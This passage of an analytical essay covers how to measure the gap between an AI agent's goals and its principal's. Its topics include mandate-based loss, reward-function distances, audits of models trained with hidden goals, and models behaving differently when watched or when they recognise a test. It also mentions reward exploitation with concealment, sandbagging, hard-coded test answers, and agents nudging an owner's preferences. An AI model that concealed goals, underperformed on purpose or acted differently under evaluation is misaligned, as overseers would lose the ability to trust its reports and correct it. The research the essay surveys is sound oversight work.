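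A firm can't correct the error by studying its own past more closely, but it can learn from accidents elsewhere or count near misses, such as an attempt to delete a database that a permission setting blocked. Near misses accumulate faster than disasters. To convert them into an expected loss, the firm has to estimate how often the safeguard would have failed, and safeguard failures are also rare and have a short record.

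Missing checks and rare losses both usually make agency cost look lower than it is. They are most likely to occur together when an agent has done well for a long time and its principal has given it more authority.

### Measuring loss against a mandate

Some recent theoretical work tries to define the loss more precisely before anyone measures it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, starts from the agent's mandate, a record of what the principal has authorised, including the goals, scope, duration, acceptable risk and constraints. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it. An evaluator first determines which behaviours the mandate permits, without relying on the agent's own view of its limits. Among these, she finds the one that serves the mandate best and compares it with what the agent did:

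agency loss = V(best permitted behaviour) − V(chosen behaviour)

V measures how well a behaviour serves the mandate, given what the evaluator can establish about the situation. For behaviour within the agent's authority, the loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no permitted behaviour would have been better. Ferreira scores behaviour outside the agent's authority separately, by severity, so an unauthorised act that happens to turn out well can't offset losses elsewhere.

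Suppose the booking firm's mandate tells the agent to repair the double charge and forbids it to touch the password code:

| What the agent does | Value to the firm | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the deep repair | 700 | 0 |
| Makes the deep repair and redesigns the payment page unasked | 650 | 50 |
| Applies the quick patch | 300 | 400 |
| Solves the problem by changing the password code | 800 | None calculated; scored as a violation |

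The definition avoids the negative costs that came from comparing the agent with the owner. It also covers excess work, which a count of completed tasks would miss or even reward. Because the evaluator may know more than the agent, there can be a loss even when the agent did its best with poor information. Ferreira sorts losses by source, such as a misunderstood mandate, missing information or poor coordination, but doesn't claim that the categories add up to the total, since they may overlap.

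The formula's baseline is more demanding than a loyal agent with the same skill and knowledge. If the evaluator counts the deep repair among the permitted behaviours but the agent lacks the skill to make it, the formula assigns a loss of 400 for incompetence, although Ferreira says that agency loss shouldn't be read as a failure of capability. The formula also leaves out monitoring and bonding costs, so a firm could bring the measured loss to zero by having an engineer supervise everything the agent does.

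A mandate can be as incomplete as any other instruction. Mark's recommendation system, which raised both engagement and polarisation, might score a loss of zero against the mandate he gave it, unless the evaluator read his unstated wishes into it. Someone also has to supply V and the best permitted behaviour. Ferreira expects these reference values to come from benchmarks in tests, and from the record and the principal's corrections in operation. The booking firm could therefore measure the loss only where an engineer still looks at the work. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements.

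*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) measures safety loss and efficiency loss separately. Safety loss is the expected share of delegation decisions that fall outside a permitted set, and efficiency loss is the expected cost of unfinished or poorly executed tasks. Never letting an agent act alone reduces safety loss but leaves the principal with all the work, while delegating everything relieves the principal of that work but increases safety loss. Safety loss counts every forbidden decision equally, so restarting a server at the wrong hour counts as much as deleting the customer database. Ferreira's severity scores avoid this problem, but someone has to set them.

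Both approaches separate violations from poor choices within the rules. This is useful even without a reliable V, because the firm only has to search its logs to find out whether the agent touched the password code. Measuring how much the firm lost to a quick patch requires knowing what the deep repair would have been worth.

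## Measuring how far the agent's goals differ from the principal's

A firm can know how much a quick patch cost without knowing why the agent applied it. The agent may have been trying to close the bug report rather than produce sound code, or it may have been unable to make the deeper repair. Good work is just as ambiguous, because an agent may repair the code properly either because it shares the firm's goals or because it expects an engineer to read the change.

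The booking firm can run experiments to separate these explanations. It could tell the agent that a senior engineer will check whether the repair also fixes refunds. If an agent that usually patches now makes the deep repair, it apparently already had the skill. But the agent also learned from the announcement that refunds matter, so it may just have understood the job better. To conclude anything about goals, the firm has to assume that the announcement changed the agent's reasons for being careful and not its knowledge of the job.

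### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation can't remove the need for such assumptions. Their paper is about machines that infer what people want, but the argument applies to any decision-maker. They divide a decision-maker into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

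Suppose the agent always chooses a patch over a deep repair. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of a patch | Value of a deep repair | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest value |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | Patches, whatever the values are |

An agent's observed behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because for every reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. For example, an agent that always picks the lowest-value option could have exactly the same goals as the firm and choose wrongly every time. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict every action.

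Their main result is that an observer can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest explanation. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only two minus signs, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. An explanation that copies the behaviour and assigns no goals is close to the simplest possible. The explanation a person would find reasonable, with realistic preferences and blind spots, is probably longer, though this is a conjecture. Program length also depends somewhat on the programming language.

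Yet people constantly infer one another's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to reach them.

A common assumption is that the agent usually picks what it values more, but makes random mistakes. In the standard version, the probability that it patches is

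1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more it values the patch than the deep repair, and β is how consistently it acts on its values. If the agent patches 88% of the time, βΔ is about 2. That fits β = 1 and Δ = 2, but also β = 4 and Δ = 0.5, or β = −1 and Δ = −2. Assuming that β is positive settles which repair the agent prefers. To find out how strongly it prefers it, the firm also has to know β, perhaps from jobs where the goal isn't in doubt.

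The assumption fails if the mistakes aren't random. An agent that always misreads one type of log file and patches as a result will appear to strongly prefer patching, and each further case will make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes none of the agent's choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data, and worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique answer is often unnecessary because all the remaining candidates may lead to the same outcome. But the booking firm needs to know whether they lead to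 the same outcome in the *next* job. An agent that patches to save time and one that patches to avoid touching payment code will treat a double charge alike, but they may handle a fault in the password code differently.

### Distances between reward functions

Even if somebody had written down the firm's goals and the agent's as reward functions, subtracting one from the other would be a poor way to compare them. If one function is 100 times the other, their values are far apart even though the preferences are identical. Two functions with tiny values can be close even if they rank everything in opposite order.

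EPIC, a measure that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), avoids both problems. It first removes "shaping", which means rewards for intermediate progress that cancel out later. For example, a developer might give the agent 10 points for locating a fault and subtract them again when the report closes. This changes when the agent receives points but not which behaviour earns the most. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions over many situations and actions:

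distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the reward functions differ only in scale, a constant or shaping. It is about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

A small EPIC distance limits how much value the principal loses if an agent perfectly optimises the wrong reward function. But the limit depends on the size of the reward function's values, many of which may be for events that can't happen. Two functions that assign similar values to impossible events can have a small EPIC distance even if they assign different values to possible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

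Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore developed a family of distances that take into account how the environment actually works. Let J₁ be the principal's expected value from a way of behaving, and suppose the agent's reward function rates behaviour π₂ at least as highly as π₁. For a STARC distance d between the two reward functions,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest possible J₁ − lowest possible J₁) × d

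The left side is what the principal loses if the agent switches from π₁ to π₂. The constant U doesn't depend on the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so whenever the distance is large, the agent would accept some switch that makes the principal lose a lot. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with theirs up to constant factors.

STARC and EPIC both measure the distance between reward functions. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 situations and four actions, STARC's correlation with the value lost was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, STARC correctly ordered several reward functions by their distance from the original. But a function equivalent to the original, which should have had a distance of 0, came out at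 about 0.90, while the exact opposite came out at 1.71. Such estimates can show which of two reward functions is closer to the original, but not whether either is close.

### A small distance and a large loss

The constant U can be large enough to make the guarantee useless. Suppose the booking firm's agent has 1,000 ways to close a report, whose values to the firm are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The agent's reward function agrees with the firm's on 999 of them but gives its highest reward to the one worth least to the firm.

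The correlation between the two functions is 0.994, and the distance is only about 0.05. How much the firm loses depends on how many options the agent considers before it picks the one with the highest reward:

| Options considered | Chance that the harmful one is among them | Average value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.80 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.78 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.00 |
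| 1,000 | 100% | −1.00 |

An agent that searches every option gives the firm the worst possible outcome. STARC's guarantee still holds, because U must be at least 18 in this case, and a bound of 18 times the distance permits a total loss. The distance averages over all options, whereas an agent that optimises hard picks the one where the goals differ. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy theorem describes the same danger for attributes the proxy omits.

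*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the true reward often rises at first and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy. If the principal knows an upper limit on the angle between the two reward functions (another measure of distance), she can calculate when to stop training so that the true reward hasn't begun to fall. This method often stops training too early, because under most of the reward functions within that limit, the reward would still have been rising.

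None of these measures applies directly to a language model, because its parameters contain no readable list of how much it values each outcome. The developer has the reward function used in training, but the model may not have learned to pursue it, so comparing that function with the firm's wishes would only show whether the developer set a good target. The firm could try to infer a reward function from the model's choices, but it would need the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It would also have to write down its own goals as a reward function, which is difficult for the same reasons that instructions are incomplete.

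### Separating alignment from capability

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures alignment and capability separately. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the principal's and the agent's values, after both are put on a common scale. With the scale used in the paper's experiments, this equals 1 minus the correlation-based distance above. Capability is how much the agent gains, by its own standards, as a share of what it could have gained.

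Suppose a deep repair is worth 700 to the booking firm, a patch 300 and doing nothing 0. One agent values the same three outcomes at 6, 10 and 0, so it prefers the patch. Another has the firm's values but fails to find the deep repair.

| Agent | Alignment | Capability | What it does | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers patches | 0.51 | 1 | Patches | 300 |
| Has the firm's goals but little skill | 1 | 0.43 | Patches | 300 |

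The firm loses 400 either way. Sourbut and colleagues prove that alignment and capability can occur in any combination, and derive an upper limit on the principal's loss that grows as either one falls. As with STARC, the limit contains constants that can make it loose. In their simulations, it became looser in larger games.

Sourbut and colleagues also consider several principals whose agents interact. For example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4. Even if each car shares its passenger's preferences perfectly, the passengers lose an average of 1 each because the cars don't cooperate.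 Sourbut and colleagues therefore add two measures for the group, namely how similar the agents' goals are and how well the agents overcome their differences.

In their experiments, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, but the estimates used a list of outcomes with each agent's true payoffs. For an AI agent, capability is usually easier to estimate, because a firm can test the agent's skill on jobs with known answers, but nobody can look up its payoffs.

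### Changing who is watching

One way to test whether an agent behaves well only when watched is to keep the task the same and change who is watching. Phelps and Ranson (2023) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Of Models and Tin Men*. They told the model that it was a shop's chatbot and should act in the customer's best interests, but also that it represented the oil company Shell and believed in fossil fuels. The customer had $50,000 and strongly preferred an electric car. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000.

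The model had to pick a car and explain why. Phelps and Ranson told it that the explanation would go to the customer, to Shell, to both or to neither, and ran each version 30 times at each of two settings for randomness. Their published averages imply the following counts:

| Model | Chose the Porsche when Shell would see the explanation | Chose the Porsche when Shell wouldn't see it |
|---|---|---|
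| GPT-3.5 | 80 of 117 (68%) | 2 of 92 (2%) |
| GPT-4 | 120 of 120 (100%) | 113 of 120 (94%) |

GPT-3.5 gave no usable answer to 28 of the 120 prompts in which Shell wouldn't see the explanation. Even if it had chosen the Porsche in all 28, its share of Porsche choices would have been 25%, still far below the 68% when Shell would see the explanation. A tester would have thought GPT-3.5 mostly loyal to Shell if every prompt had said Shell would see the explanation, and loyal to the customer if none had.

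GPT-4 behaved more consistently, but against the customer's interests. Phelps and Ranson wrote the conflict into the prompt, so the result shows how two models from 2023 handled conflicting instructions, but little about the goals they acquired in training. In a control experiment, the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy, and the model represented OpenAI. Both models chose the comedy in every usable answer. But OpenAI had also trained them, so the instruction and the training both favored the comedy.

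### Audits of models with a planted goal

Experimenters can check an auditor's conclusions if they planted the goal themselves. In an early experiment of this kind in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and to conceal that it was doing so (described in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. In another such experiment that year, investigators could not identify the models that underperformed on purpose through conversation alone.

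Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor and many more models. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or passing off code with hard-coded test answers as a complete solution. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

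The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

| Audits | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| With the best additional tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
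| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool has a helper model write the beginnings of many different texts, which the target then continues outside the usual chat format. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were the easiest to audit. The hardest had learned it from examples and had undergone the stronger training against confessing. For that group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over conversation alone.

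Tools for looking inside the model were less useful overall, though they helped in some cases. For one model with a planted scepticism about specific AI regulations, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits through conversation alone, but in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Another tool, which shifts the internal activity towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed false leads. Even good evidence didn't always help. For the model with hard-coded test answers, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

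These success rates limit how much a clean audit can reassure a principal. Suppose the booking firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a hidden goal, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If an audit that detects such goals 58% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%.

Real audits could do better than this one, because the auditor was a small model and a more capable one might use the tools better. They could also do worse, because a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Their scoring doesn't count wrong guesses, so it doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

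### Recognising a test

Audits and tests also depend on the model behaving as it would in normal use. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of cases, except when it recognises a test. If it recognises 5% of tests, the evaluator observes shortcuts in 9.5% of tests. If a later version recognises half of all tests, the observed rate drops to 5%, although the agent's goals haven't changed. An evaluator who doesn't know how often the model recognises tests could mistake the drop for progress.

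Measuring test awareness is difficult too. Evaluators can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model might notice a test without saying so, or use such phrases out of habit. *Section 4a*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit of 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. It reports that evaluation awareness was about 30% higher than for Claude Opus 4.6, but attributes this more to how the model phrased its refusals than to a change in its reasoning. If so, Mythos Preview may not have recognised more tests.

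### How developers justify their ratings

Developers have to decide whether to release a model despite this uncertainty. Anthropic publishes a risk rating with its reasons. It began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models it had deployed by that summer. The report rated the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". That risk depends on the model's goals and abilities and on the developer's safeguards. A weak or closely supervised model can therefore get a low rating even if its goals differ considerably from its principal's, so the booking firm can't read the rating as a measure of how often its agent will choose a patch.

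Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rests on several linked claims. One is about what to expect before any testing, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of deliberately producing subtly misaligned models. Another is that the tests found no dangerous, coherent goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. A third is that the model couldn't have undermined those tests, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks.

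Each of these claims adds less to the others if they can fail for the same reason, as with AI checkers that share a blind spot. For instance, if the model recognises tests better than anyone thinks, the tests may have failed to reveal its goals, and the claim that it couldn't undermine the tests is also wrong.

METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks of normal use are good evidence about frequent misbehaviour but weak evidence about a goal the model would act on only in rare, high-stakes situations.

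Anthropic has assessed some later models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's abilities and that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, refers to the earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". It adds that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and has no new concerning alignment properties. Comparison saves work and makes sense if the models are similar. But any mistake about the older model carries over to the assessment of the newer one, and a tendency that both models hide will not appear as a difference.

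The ratings have been rising slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, rates the model's alignment risk as "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), so the new rating seems to be based at least partly on what models had actually done. Neither rating corresponds to a published number, so nobody can check later whether "very low" was accurate.

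### When the principal's goals change

People often have no settled answer to what they want, although the principal's goals have so far served as a fixed point for measuring the agent's. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a puzzle about risk. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

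Suppose the booking firm's owner says which repair she prefers in each of 100 pairs. A month later, she answers the same questions in a different order and reverses 12 of her answers. If the agent also disagrees with 12 of her first answers, it matches them as often as she does, so the firm can't treat those 12 disagreements as misalignment. Asking more questions would give a more precise average rate of disagreement, but it wouldn't show which of her two conflicting answers to a question was right.

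The agent can also influence what the owner wants. Suppose she at first gives speed a weight of 40% and durable code 60%, while the agent acts as if the weights were 80% and 20%. The agent's weekly summaries to her begin with the number of reports it has closed. By the end of the year, she gives speed a weight of 70%. The gap on speed has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 10, although the agent still acts on the same weights as before.

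This need not be manipulation, since she may have learned from the summaries that customers care more about speed than she thought. In that case the agent was right and her original weights were a poor standard. But the summaries may instead have drawn her attention to the figure on which the agent does best. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. Applying this test requires knowing her reward function, which, by their own theorem, nobody can infer from her behaviour alone.

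The firm can at least record the two kinds of change separately. It can save the owner's original answers, have her judge some repairs before she reads the agent's recommendation, and ask the same questions of an engineer who doesn't receive the summaries. If he has seen the same complaints and sales figures as she has and still gives speed 40% at the end of the year, the summaries are the more likely cause of her change of mind.
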